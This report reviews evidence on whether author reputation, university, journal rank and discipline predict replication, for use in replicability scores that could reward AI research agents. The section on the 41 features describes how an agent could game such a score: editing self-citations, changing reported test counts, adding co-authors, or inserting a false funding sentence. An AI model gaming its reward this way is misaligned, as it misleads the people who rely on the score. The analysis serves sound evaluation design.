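# Author, journal and field features in replicability scores for AI-written research

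## What is a replicability score, and which of its inputs are outside an AI agent's control?

A replicability score estimates the probability that a research claim would hold up if someone tested it again with new data. It usually runs from 0 to 1. A computer model calculates it from information about the paper, such as the reported statistics, the wording, the authors' records and the journal. Such scores can help people decide which findings to retest and how far to trust the rest. They could also be used to train a research agent, an AI system that runs studies and writes them up, by serving as its reward for each paper. To raise its score, the agent can change some inputs, for example by adding references or reporting fewer tests, but nothing it writes will change the reputation of the professor who signs the paper.

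### What a score predicts

A replication tests a published claim again, using either new data or existing data that the original researchers did not use. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted this for 274 claims from 164 papers. They counted a replication as a success if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated, but the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of judging success. A replicability score therefore estimates success by a particular criterion, most commonly statistical significance in the original direction.

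Reproducibility, a weaker check, means getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the replications, reports that 74% of the 143 papers researchers reanalyzed reproduced at least approximately. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had models reanalyze 180 published studies and concluded that the models can serve as a screening tool. But a reanalysis cannot show whether the effect would turn up in a different sample of people, which is what a replicability score addresses.

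Finding out whether a result replicates takes a long time. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports how long each stage took in a project that set out to replicate experiments from 53 papers. On average, the team needed 30 weeks to design a replication, 19 to get the protocol through peer review, 12 to prepare, 90 to do the experiments, 24 to analyze and write, and 22 for the final review, a total of 197 weeks, or nearly four years. Laboratory work with animals and cell lines is presumably slower than most, but other fields have obstacles to replication too. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) point out that replicating is expensive and earns less credit than original research, and they warn that AI is speeding up the production of papers beyond what anyone can verify.

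A score is available immediately, so its accuracy matters, but early methods did poorly. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three quite different systems, and none could tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones. Later attempts did better, and the better scores are now informative. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers a public competition that began in 2025, in which teams submitted a score between 0 and 1 for each claim. The organizers graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second and 8 of 15 did in the third. Among the third-round claims, 61% of those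 in the top fifth of scores replicated, against 29% in the bottom fifth. These figures use each team's best entry, which the organizers could identify only after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy.

### Using a score as a reward

A reward model is a model whose output developers use as a grade when they train another model or choose among that model's outputs. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the other model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

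Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, applied the idea to research, with citations in place of human preferences. Citations resemble replications in one respect, since nobody knows the outcome until long after the paper is written. The team took 2.1 million papers and formed 720,341 pairs, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had gathered significantly more citations than the other. A model named Scientific Judge learned to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, and its 30-billion-parameter version got 82.7% of test pairs right. It then became the reward model for Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. For each prompt, Scientific Thinker writes a group of *G* ideas, the judge compares every idea with every other, and the reward for idea *i* is its share of wins:

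*r*ᵢ = (number of rivals that idea *i* beats) / (*G* − 1)

An idea that beats six of seven rivals earns 6/7, years before any citations arrive.

A replicability score could replace the judge. The agent would write a paper and receive a score the same day, and replications of a sample of papers would later be used to check the scores. But there is much less training data for replicability. Tong and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of labeled pairs, whereas Tyner and colleagues, a team of nearly 300, produced outcomes for 274 claims. With so few labels, a model has little chance of learning what a reliable study looks like from the text alone, so developers may be tempted to add ready-made indicators such as the authors' citation records.

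### What an agent decides in a complete study

Which of those indicators an agent can influence depends on how much of the research it controls. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a system of more than 50 cooperating AI agents that produced three psychology papers, using data from an online experiment with 288 human participants. A paper took about 17 hours of computing and $114, excluding data collection and about $4,500 in payments to participants.

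The agents chose the hypotheses and wrote them down before seeing any data. They searched the literature, calculated how many participants they needed, set the recruitment criteria, decided which data to exclude, wrote and debugged the analysis code, and drafted manuscripts of 7,000 to 8,000 words with 40 to 50 references each.

People made the remaining decisions. The researchers chose the instruments (a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire on mental imagery), which largely determined the research field. An ethics committee approved the work. A person opened the study to participants, although the software could have done so itself, and people sometimes picked the best version of a figure.

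Money and data were also outside the agents' control, at least in part. The agents calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but they had to use the data from the first study, which had 277 usable participants after dropouts. At the same rate per person, 566 participants would have cost nearly $9,000.

The names on the paper are also outside the agent's control. Wehr and colleagues note that major scientific publishers require a substantive human contribution to every submission, and that identifiable human authors must answer for the content. As long as that holds, the career record and university attached to an agent's paper are those of whoever takes responsibility for it.

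### The 41 features of Wu and colleagues

Wu, Nivargi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Reproducibility of Social and Behavioral Science Papers Using Supervised Learning Models*, published one of the most explicit lists of inputs to a replicability score. Their software extracts 41 features from a paper and from scholarly databases. The system is old by the standards of the field, but Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, still fed the same 41 features to the trading programs in their prediction markets.

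Wu and colleagues sort the features into five groups:

- Bibliometric features include the paper's citations, the number of references, the share of references that are self-citations, the paper's age, and the rank of the first author's university (or the second author's, if the first is missing).
- Author features are the number of authors and their average publications, citations, highly influential citations and h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.
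- Venue features are six measures of the journal or conference, most of them based on citations.
- Statistical features include the smallest p-value in the text, the number of hypothesis tests and the sample size.
- Semantic features include the purposes for which the paper cites other work, whether it acknowledges a funder, and its subject field.

The team took its training labels from 139 papers with known replication results. Of these, 99 came from the Reproducibility Project, which repeated studies from three psychology journals. Another 12 came from Many Labs 1 and 28 from Many Labs 2, two projects that repeated well-known findings in many laboratories. The paper's title uses the word "reproducibility", and its text deliberately doesn't distinguish this from replicability, but the labels record replication results, so the output is a replicability score as this report uses the term.

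The five groups reflect where the software finds each number. The table below instead sorts the main features by who can change them, assuming that an agent writes the paper, people sign it, and the score arrives before submission.

| When the value is set | Features | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at writing time | Authors' average h-index, publications and citations; university rank | Nothing, if people decide who signs |
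| Settled after the paper is finished | Journal rank and other venue measures; the paper's own citations | Nothing before the score arrives |
| Chosen with the topic | Subject field and subject code | Pick another topic, where the task allows it |
| Movable | Number and type of references; number of reported tests; smallest reported p-value; sample size; funding acknowledgment | Rewrite the paper, rerun the analysis or redesign the study |
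| Depends on the arrangement | Share of self-citations; number of authors | Edit the reference list or the title page, if it has access to them |

A paper that an agent has just written has no journal and no citations, so the software has to fill in default values for them. Wu and colleagues take the subject code from a database that classifies journals rather than individual papers. Strictly, then, an unpublished paper has no subject code either, although a developer scoring it would probably assign one from its topic. The funding feature comes from software that looks for the names of organizations in the acknowledgments and does not check the funders' records, so an agent could trigger it with one false sentence.

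Experiments by Wehr and colleagues show how easily some of these features can change. When the team switched off the component that retrieves literature, the most recent reference in the resulting papers dated on average from 2019 instead of 2025, and the papers contained an average of six invented references instead of none. Without the agent that reviews the write-up, the papers drew on a smaller and more repetitive set of sources. The team also ran one study five more times from the same research question and data. The analyses differed considerably, and so presumably did the number of reported tests, yet all five runs reached the same broad conclusions. In one of the original papers, expert reviewers found unnecessary correlations for each angle in the rotation task, and each one, if reported in full, adds to the count of hypothesis tests. None of these changes affects whether the underlying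 effect is real. A larger sample costs money, but it does make the result more trustworthy.

### Why the labels mislead

Wu and colleagues also ranked their features by how well each one separates the papers that replicated from those that did not. Their main measure, the ANOVA-F value, compares the difference between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. They divided every value by the largest, so the top feature, the share of self-citations, scores 1. The number of authors came second with 0.915.

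An agent may be able to change both the self-citation share and the number of authors, even though they look like facts about the authors. The software computes the self-citation share by matching the surnames and first initials of the paper's authors against those in the reference list. An agent that drafts the reference list for a human research group can leave out the group's earlier papers, or add a dozen of them, without changing the study. The number of authors is the number of names the software finds on the paper. The agent controls that number if it fills in the title page and nobody checks it, but not if a university office supplies the author list.

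The next four features in the ranking were the number of influential references (0.860), the number of references cited for their results (0.605), the number of hypothesis tests (0.578) and the number of influential papers cited for their methods (0.552). Whoever prepares the manuscript therefore supplies all six leading features. The strongest pure measure of reputation, the authors' average citations, reached 0.397, and one journal measure reached only 0.036.

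The ranking is better evidence of what a score might come to rely on than of what makes research replicate, and its exact order is not very reliable. The F value shows that a feature differs between the groups but not in which direction, and 139 papers are few for comparing dozens of features. Sample size was never ranked, because the software found a real value for only 14 papers and the team dropped it. The classifiers were also weak. The best-known result, an F1 score of 0.68 (F1 combines precision and recall), came from a model that correctly identified 99% of the replicable papers. That implies a precision of about 0.52, so the model must have labeled nearly every paper replicable.

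Unlike self-citation, sample size can be less under an agent's control than it appears. It seems like the most obvious thing for a researcher to choose, and the agents did choose it in Wehr and colleagues' first study, but they could not in the third.

Whether a feature is fixed therefore depends on what the agent is permitted to do. Let *A* be the set of all courses of action open to the agent between receiving its task and receiving its score, and let *x*(*a*) be the feature's value after course of action *a*. The feature is fixed relative to *A* if *x*(*a*) is the same for every *a* in *A*, and movable otherwise. Adding options to *A* can make a fixed feature movable, but not the reverse.

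One new permission can also give an agent control over several features. The h-index in this system is an average over all authors, and the university rank normally follows the first author's affiliation. An agent allowed to add a well-known co-author can therefore change both the average h-index and the author count, and one allowed to reorder the names can change the university rank. Control over the subject code also depends on the setup. Wehr and colleagues told their agents which psychological tasks to use, which in practice fixes the code. That guidance is optional, though, and without it the system looks for a research field itself and can change the code.

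## Do author reputation, institution and journal predict replication?

Author reputation, university rank and journal rank are weak predictors of replication at best, and studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. The original paper's statistics predict replication better, especially the effect size and the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). Researchers have retested so few findings that most studies of this question reuse data from the same replication projects, above all the Reproducibility Project in psychology. Two studies may therefore agree only because they share data.

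### A model trained on 131 replications

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of four projects that repeated experiments in psychology and economics. The projects covered 144 effects, of which 131 had complete data. Of those, 56 replicated by the usual criterion, a significant effect in the original direction, and 75 did not.

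The team gathered as many features of each study as it could, without needing a theoretical reason to include each one. Some were statistical, such as the sample size, the effect size and the p-value. Others were about the paper and its authors: page length, citations, the number of authors and their past success. The data also included facts about the replication known in advance, such as the seniority of the people running it.

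The most accurate model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random subset of the features and sorts studies by a series of cutoffs. A tree might first separate large samples from small ones, then simple effects from interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. To see how the model would do on new studies, the team repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

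The model classified 70% of the held-out studies correctly, against 57% for a rule that always predicts failure. It was better at recognizing failures (80% correct) than successes (56%). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen replicable finding above a randomly chosen non-replicable one, was 0.77, with a median of 0.79 over 100 rounds of testing. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. No model could reach 1 here, because even a real effect sometimes fails to replicate by chance.

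The team also registered predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before another project repeated them. The model got 15 of the 21 right (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. That is only two more than predicting success every time would have got right, since 13 of the 21 (62%) replicated. A prediction market, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, was more accurate. Its prices differed from the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.43 for the model.

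The trees relied most on the original study's statistical power, p-value and effect size. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. The team calculated it from the original result, so these three features contain largely the same information. A model with only the effect size and p-value did somewhat worse than the full model, which suggests that other features helped too. One was whether the finding was an interaction. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects. Longer papers and papers with more authors were less likely to replicate.

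Removing the labels for discipline (economics, social psychology or cognitive psychology) barely changed the model's performance. In these data, social psychologists tested interactions in 44% of cases and cognitive psychologists in 27%, and effects were smaller in social psychology. A model without the labels can still capture much of the difference between the fields through features such as effect size and whether the study tested an interaction.

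Altmejd and colleagues included the authors' gender composition and seniority in their model, and they acknowledge that a model using such features could discriminate. They say that a developer could drop these features and lose little accuracy, but that the model might still discriminate because other features could carry the same information. So if accuracy holds up after a developer removes an author feature, accuracy alone cannot show whether the feature never mattered or other features took its place.

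### Author records in 14,126 psychology papers

The largest study of author reputation is *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). Its first author, Wu Youyou, is not the Wu who led the team behind the 41 features. The researchers trained a model on the text of 388 papers whose findings other teams had retested, then used it to score 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. The average score was 0.42.

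Papers scored higher if their authors had published more and had greater citation impact. Neither the prestige of an author's university nor the paper's own citation count made a difference. Papers that drew more media attention scored lower. Uzzi summed up the findings in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), saying that replicability "has little to do with prestige".

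But the outcome in this analysis is a model's score. Nobody repeated those 14,126 studies, although the paper's abstract describes the results as if they were about replication itself. The team found that papers by well-published psychologists read more like the training papers that replicated. Experienced researchers may do sounder work, choose different topics or write differently, and the scores cannot separate these explanations.

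Two groups of critics wrote to the journal. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model from the team's data and part of its code. They found 37 duplicates among the 388 training papers, and three papers with conflicting labels. Duplicates can inflate a model's test results because the model may be tested on a paper it was trained on. Their first rebuild had an AUC of 0.68, below the published 0.74. But when they removed these 40 entries and also adjusted the model's settings, the AUC rose to 0.76, so the duplicates probably don't account for the model's accuracy.

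Mottelson and Kontogiorgos's other objection, that the scores are correlated with writing style, matters more for the finding about authors. In 100 papers, the scores rose with the number of nouns (a correlation of 0.29) and fell with the number of named entities, such as people and places (−0.45). Of 220 measures of language, 75 correlated significantly with the scores, where chance alone would produce about 11, but only five remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The journal also largely determines a paper's subfield in these data, so a journal's prestige and house style could influence the scores for a whole subfield. The advantage of well-published authors could therefore come from their prose, though the scores could still be right, since careful researchers may also write in a particular way.

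Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, led the other letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Some of her co-authors explain the objections in an essay, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argue that 388 papers are far too few to train a model on, and that these papers are unusual because most come from prestigious journals and earlier replicators had considered them important enough to retest. A model can lose much of its accuracy on papers that differ even slightly from those it was trained on. They also expect researchers to change their wording once the scores have consequences.

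The original study included a check of this kind, in which the team trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another. The critics reply that papers also differ in other ways, such as where in the world their authors work. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) responded to both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. According to the essay, the reply did not address the substance of the criticism, but the essay's authors are a party to the dispute.

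The labels are also open to question. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, notes that the team used the replicators' own verdicts on whether a study had replicated. In the Reproducibility Project, 39% of studies passed by that standard, but 68% show a significant effect in the original direction if researchers pool the original and new data. Lee would not expect a model trained on the first measure to predict the second reliably, and a feature such as author reputation could also predict one but not the other. Pooling has a weakness too, because it includes the original results, and published studies tend to overstate their effects.

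### Reputation and real replications

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used the 100 studies in the Reproducibility Project to test whether reputation predicts replication. Neither the first author's citation count nor a rating of the institution's prestige predicted whether the finding replicated.

Their estimate for citations is fairly precise. In their model, if a finding has a 50% chance of replicating, 1,000 more citations for its first author would probably put that chance between 45% and 51%. The estimate for prestige is less certain. One more point on the prestige scale could lower a 50% chance to 42% or raise it to 57%.

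The real replications and the 14,126 scores gave the same result for university prestige. They differed on the author's record, which was related to the scores but not to the replications. Sample size could explain part of this difference, because a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant with 100 studies, but only 0.017 with 14,126 papers. Both results would fit a real but very small advantage for well-published authors, or a model that gives higher scores to the way such authors write. Either way, the author's record would add little to a score's accuracy.

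The strongest result about universities is a negative one from biology. In *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility*, Lemaitre, Popelka and colleagues (2026) identified 1,006 major claims in 400 papers on the fruit fly immune system, published from 1959 to 2011, and checked whether later work supported them. Several laboratories also ran new experiments on 45 claims that nobody had followed up. The team classed 61% of the claims as verified and 7% as challenged, meaning that later evidence contradicted them. Another 24% remained untested, and most of the rest were partly verified.

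The team then estimated how each characteristic was related to the odds of a claim being challenged, taking the others into account. Claims from universities in the top 50 of the Shanghai ranking had 3.7 times the odds of claims from unranked institutions, though the plausible range is wide, from about 1.6 to 9.4.

Part of this pattern may reflect which claims people chose to test. The new experiments contradicted 38 of the 45 claims, and those 38 are more than half of the 69 challenged claims in the study. The team had picked 31 of the 45 because they looked suspicious. All 31 failed, and 26 of them came from high-impact or top journals. If famous laboratories attract more suspicion and more follow-up, their errors are more likely to be found.

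A reviewer of the revised paper, *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, raised the related problem that the main model groups untested claims with verified ones. If other scientists ignore work from less prestigious institutions, that work will look more reliable than it is. The university effect shrank when the team left out the untested claims, but it held up in nearly all of the alternative analyses. The effect is worth taking seriously, at least for this field, though its size is doubtful.

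The same study gives little support to judging a claim by its authors' output. Neither first authors nor laboratory heads with more papers in the field had a clearly different share of challenged claims. Only three first authors stood out for their challenged claims once the team allowed for chance. A tenth of the first authors were responsible for 74% of the challenged claims, but there were only 69 such claims among 289 first authors, so a few people were bound to account for most of them.

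Experience in the field looked more promising than general productivity. Among scientists who started their laboratories after 1995, those who had already been first authors in another fruit-fly immunity laboratory had 3.5% of their claims challenged, compared with 8.2% for the others. This difference also became uncertain once the model included the other characteristics. An h-index would not isolate this experience, because it counts citations from every field a person has worked in.

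### Journal rank

The usual measure of a journal's rank is its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. As Lee recounts, it began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People later used it to measure the scientific impact of journals, and then of individual papers and authors.

Dougherty and Horne compared journals' impact factors with the results of 190 attempts to replicate findings from 27 journals. Eighty attempts succeeded, and findings from journals with higher impact factors replicated less often. They estimate that if findings in one journal have a 50% chance of replicating, findings in a journal with 2.7 times the impact factor would have about a 31% chance.

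The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The authors also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. It favored an effect over no effect by 1.5 to 1, which is close to even. It rose to 6.6 to 1 when they left out eight papers from journals with impact factors above 10. They had not registered the analysis in advance, and they used impact factors from 2017 even for much older papers.

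Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), in *Deep impact*, argued that prestigious journals publish less reliable work. Most of their evidence was indirect. Studies linking genes to psychiatric traits were more likely to overestimate the effect if they appeared in higher-ranked journals. Retractions were also much more common there, although Brembs and colleagues accept that closer scrutiny explains some of that. They could cite only three replication projects, all in preclinical medicine, with success rates too low to reveal any relationship with journal rank. A later review, *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, still found that replication projects covered too few journals for a firm comparison.

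Other indirect measures give conflicting results. Brembs and colleagues found no relationship between impact factor and statistical power in 650 neuroscience studies. Dougherty and Horne cite two studies, one in social psychology and one in cognitive neuroscience, that found a negative correlation of about −0.42. Some evidence favors prestigious journals, whose papers contain slightly fewer errors in reported statistics and fewer duplicated images.

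In fruit-fly research, claims in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* had 1.8 times the odds of being challenged compared with claims in low-impact journals. The plausible range is 0.6 to 5, so the true odds could be lower or higher than in low-impact journals. The association weakened when the team left out untested claims, but became significant when they used the impact factor itself instead of three broad categories. The journals just below the top three had the best ratio of verified to challenged claims. If that pattern is real, a score that only rises or only falls with journal rank will misjudge some journals.

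None of these studies found that results in higher-ranked journals replicate more often, so developers have no good reason to raise a paper's score because of its journal. They don't have a strong reason to lower it either.

### Citations to the paper

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it remained after controlling for field, number of authors and other characteristics.

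They suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting results. As support, they note that researchers in prediction markets can often tell which findings will fail to replicate, yet journals published those findings. They acknowledge that their data do not test this explanation directly.

With 190 replications, Dougherty and Horne found no clear relationship between citations and replication success, though their estimate leaned slightly toward highly cited papers replicating more often. The choice of papers may explain why their result differs from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only projects with objective rules for selecting papers, so they left out the Many Labs projects, in which researchers chose the findings themselves. Dougherty and Horne included those projects, and their well-known findings would raise the success rate among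 highly cited papers if many of them replicated. A model trained on both kinds of project could give citations a positive or negative weight, depending on the mix.

Citation counts can also change after a replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no significant change in the gap once the failures were public, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger set of 228 failed papers and estimated an average decline of 14%. If citations do decline after a failure, counts collected after a replication partly reflect its outcome. A model trained on those counts would appear more accurate than it could be on a new paper, which has no citations.

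### All 41 features in a prediction market

Chakravorti and colleagues tested the 41 features together on recent claims. They trained artificial traders on 402 replications, including 252 in psychology and 99 in economics. Each trader represents one training paper and buys shares in success if that paper replicated and failure if it didn't. It trades when a new paper's features are close enough to its own. The final price of a success share, between 0 and 1, is the market's estimate of the probability of replication.

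The test set had 30 claims, five from each of six fields. The artificial market's final prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate. According to the outcomes listed in the paper, 17 of the 30 did, which makes the market's accuracy 57%, the same as always predicting success.

The prices also barely distinguished the claims that replicated, which had an average price of 0.67, from those that did not, which averaged 0.66. The AUC calculated from the published prices is about 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 30 claims. The Brier score is 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 that results from predicting 0.5 for every claim.

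In the 15 markets with only human traders, who had read the papers, prices ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, a much wider range than in the artificial market. The human markets were right on 9 of the 15 claims, and the artificial market was right on 8 of the same claims. In the hybrid markets, where people and artificial traders traded together, the final price was right for 16 of the 30 claims. The hybrid prices were still closer to the outcomes on average in four of the six fields.

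Besides the features, the artificial market's settings may have kept its prices in a narrow range. For example, the researchers limited how many artificial traders could act at any moment so that people could trade for 12 hours. They did not report results without the author or journal features, so we cannot tell from this test whether those features helped or hurt.

Still, Altmejd and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.77 with fewer than a third as many training cases. They tested it mainly on studies from the same projects it was trained on, which is easier than predicting claims from new fields. They also had the p-value and effect size of the result under test, whereas the software behind the 41 features takes the smallest p-value anywhere in the text. Better information about the claim may improve predictions more than adding facts about its authors and journal.

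### Findings by feature

In this table, "negative" means that higher values went with fewer successful replications, more challenged claims or lower scores.

| Feature | Direction | Strength | Was the outcome a real replication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original effect size and strength of the p-value (Altmejd and colleagues) | Positive | Strongest predictors in the model | Yes, 131 |
| Discipline label (Altmejd and colleagues) | Varies by discipline | Almost no loss when removed | Yes, 131 |
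| Authors' publications and citations (Wu, Yang and Uzzi) | Positive | Unclear; could reflect writing style | No, a model's score |
| First author's citations (Dougherty and Horne) | None found | Close to zero | Yes, 100 |
| University prestige (Wu, Yang and Uzzi) | None found | No relationship | No, a model's score |
| University prestige (Dougherty and Horne) | None found | Close to zero, but less certain | Yes, 100 |
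| Top-50 university (Lemaitre and colleagues) | Negative | 3.7 times the odds of a challenge; size doubtful | Partly; mostly later literature, plus 45 new tests |
| Journal impact factor (Dougherty and Horne) | Negative | Large estimate, weak evidence | Yes, 190 |
| *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* (Lemaitre and colleagues) | Negative | Uncertain; could be zero | Partly; mostly later literature, plus 45 new tests |
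| Paper's citations (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | Negative | 153 more citations for failed papers | Yes, 80 |
| Paper's citations (Dougherty and Horne) | None found | Slightly positive estimate | Yes, 190 |
| Paper's citations (Wu, Yang and Uzzi) | None found | No relationship | No, a model's score |
| All 41 features together (Chakravorti and colleagues) | Not separated | No better than always predicting success | Yes, 30 |

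## How much do replication rates differ between fields?

The largest comparison so far, from 2026, found no clear difference in replication rates between six social science disciplines. Smaller projects had suggested large differences, for example that experimental economics replicates better than psychology, but economics had the lowest rate in the 2026 comparison. A replicability score trained on the smaller projects could learn to add or subtract points for a paper's field. There is better evidence for differences between narrower subfields, such as social and cognitive psychology.

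### The earlier projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of the Reproducibility Project in psychology, in which 35 of 97 originally positive findings replicated (36%). The rate was 50% in cognitive psychology (21 of 42) and 25% in social psychology (14 of 55). Given these counts, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percentage points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Differences between journals do not explain the gap, because it also appears within *Psychological Science*, where 8 of 15 cognitive findings replicated (53%), compared with 7 of 24 social ones (29%).

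The collaboration attributes the gap partly to weaker original effects in social psychology and partly to study design. Cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which makes an effect easier to detect with few participants. These differences may explain why Altmejd and colleagues' model did almost as well without discipline labels.

Economics seemed to do better. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and 11 replicated (61%). They suggest this may be partly because experimental economists pay participants substantial sums that depend on their choices, do not deceive them, and publish the experiments' instructions. But with only 18 experiments, the true rate could be from about 39% to 80%. Camerer and colleagues also call it premature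 to draw strong conclusions about disciplines, because other differences between the two projects could explain the result.

In laboratory cancer research, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) found that 42 of 97 positive effects replicated (43%). Many of these effects came from the same experiments, so the plausible range is wide, from 25% to 62%. Counted by paper, 8 of 19 replicated (42%). Two drug companies had earlier reported success rates of 11% and 25% for cancer and related research, but they released too little information about their methods to explain why their rates were lower.

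Replication rates also vary widely between projects in one discipline. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* lists three psychology projects besides the Reproducibility Project. In Many Labs 1, 77% of 13 findings replicated, compared with 50% of 28 in Many Labs 2 and 30% of 10 in Many Labs 3. All three have the same discipline label, so if a model learned psychology's rate from only one of them, its estimate would depend heavily on which one.

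Reviews that pool small projects don't solve this problem. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* reviews articles from 2018 and 2019 and counts reanalyses as well as new tests. It reports success for four of five studies in economics (80%) and two of five in education (40%). Psychology's rate rose from 29% to 51% when the reviewers left out one document that described 37 studies without clearly reporting whether they succeeded.

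### Six disciplines in one project

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because one project covered every discipline with the same procedures. The replications were part of SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop confidence scores for research claims. The project tested 274 claims from papers in 54 journals.

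*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports forecasts of the replication rates from 226 people, most of them academics, made before the replications began. The table compares their average forecasts with the results. Some counts are fractions because a paper with several claims gets partial credit. For example, a paper counts as two thirds of a success if two of its three claims replicate.

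| Discipline | Papers that replicated | Rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 42% |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 49% |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 45% |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 42% |
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 43% |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 58% |
| All six | 80.8 of 164 | 49.3% | 49% |

The differences between disciplines were not statistically significant (P = 0.76). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. The three highest rates belong to the three disciplines with the fewest replications. In disciplines with more than 20, rates ranged only from 42.5% to 49%. Counting every claim separately widens the range, which then runs from 45.5% to 71.4%, but the differences are still not significant (P = 0.13). With so few papers per discipline,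 the test could easily miss a true difference of 10 percentage points, so it does not show that the rates are equal.

The forecasters predicted the overall replication rate almost exactly, but their forecasts for individual disciplines were less accurate. They expected economics to have the highest rate and education and psychology to tie for the lowest, but economics had the lowest and education the highest. Their forecasts missed the observed rates by an average of 9.5 points per discipline, whereas predicting 49% for all six would have missed by 4.6. The observed rates are so uncertain that the forecasts for economics and education could still be close to the true rates, but these results give no reason to prefer the discipline forecasts to the overall rate.

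Gordon and colleagues suspect that forecasters relied on earlier replication projects where these existed, and the psychology project had a lower success rate than the economics one. Forecasters interested in economics were also more optimistic about the field than other forecasters. A model trained on the same projects could make the same error, because its economics papers would be laboratory experiments from two top journals, while SCORE's came from nine journals, including finance journals.

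A developer could also get the field adjustment backwards by mixing replication with reproducibility. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that economics did best and education worst when researchers reanalyzed the original data, but education did better than economics in the replications. Journal policies probably account for some of this. Researchers could precisely reproduce 70.5% of papers from journals with policies such as employing a data editor or checking code before publication, compared with 40.7% from other journals. Such policies make reanalysis easier without making an effect more likely to appear in new data.

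### How much of education's lead is left after shrinkage?

Education's 63.1% rests on 13 papers, and one more failure would have reduced it to 55.4%. Statisticians handle such cases with shrinkage, which moves each group's rate toward the overall rate, and moves it further when the group is small. One way to calculate it is to add *k* imaginary papers to the field, which replicate at the overall rate:

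shrunken rate = (successes + *k* × overall rate) / (papers + *k*)

The right *k* depends on how much the true rates vary between fields. If *p* is the overall rate and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates, then *k* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*τ*². Suppose *τ* is 5 percentage points, so that about two thirds of fields have a true rate within 5 points of the average. Then *k* is about 0.25/0.0025 = 100, and the result for education is:

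(8.2 + 100 × 0.493) / (13 + 100) = 0.509

Education's lead over the average falls from 13.8 points to 1.6. The same calculation raises economics from 42.5% to 48.0%, so the gap between the top and bottom disciplines falls from about 21 points to 3.

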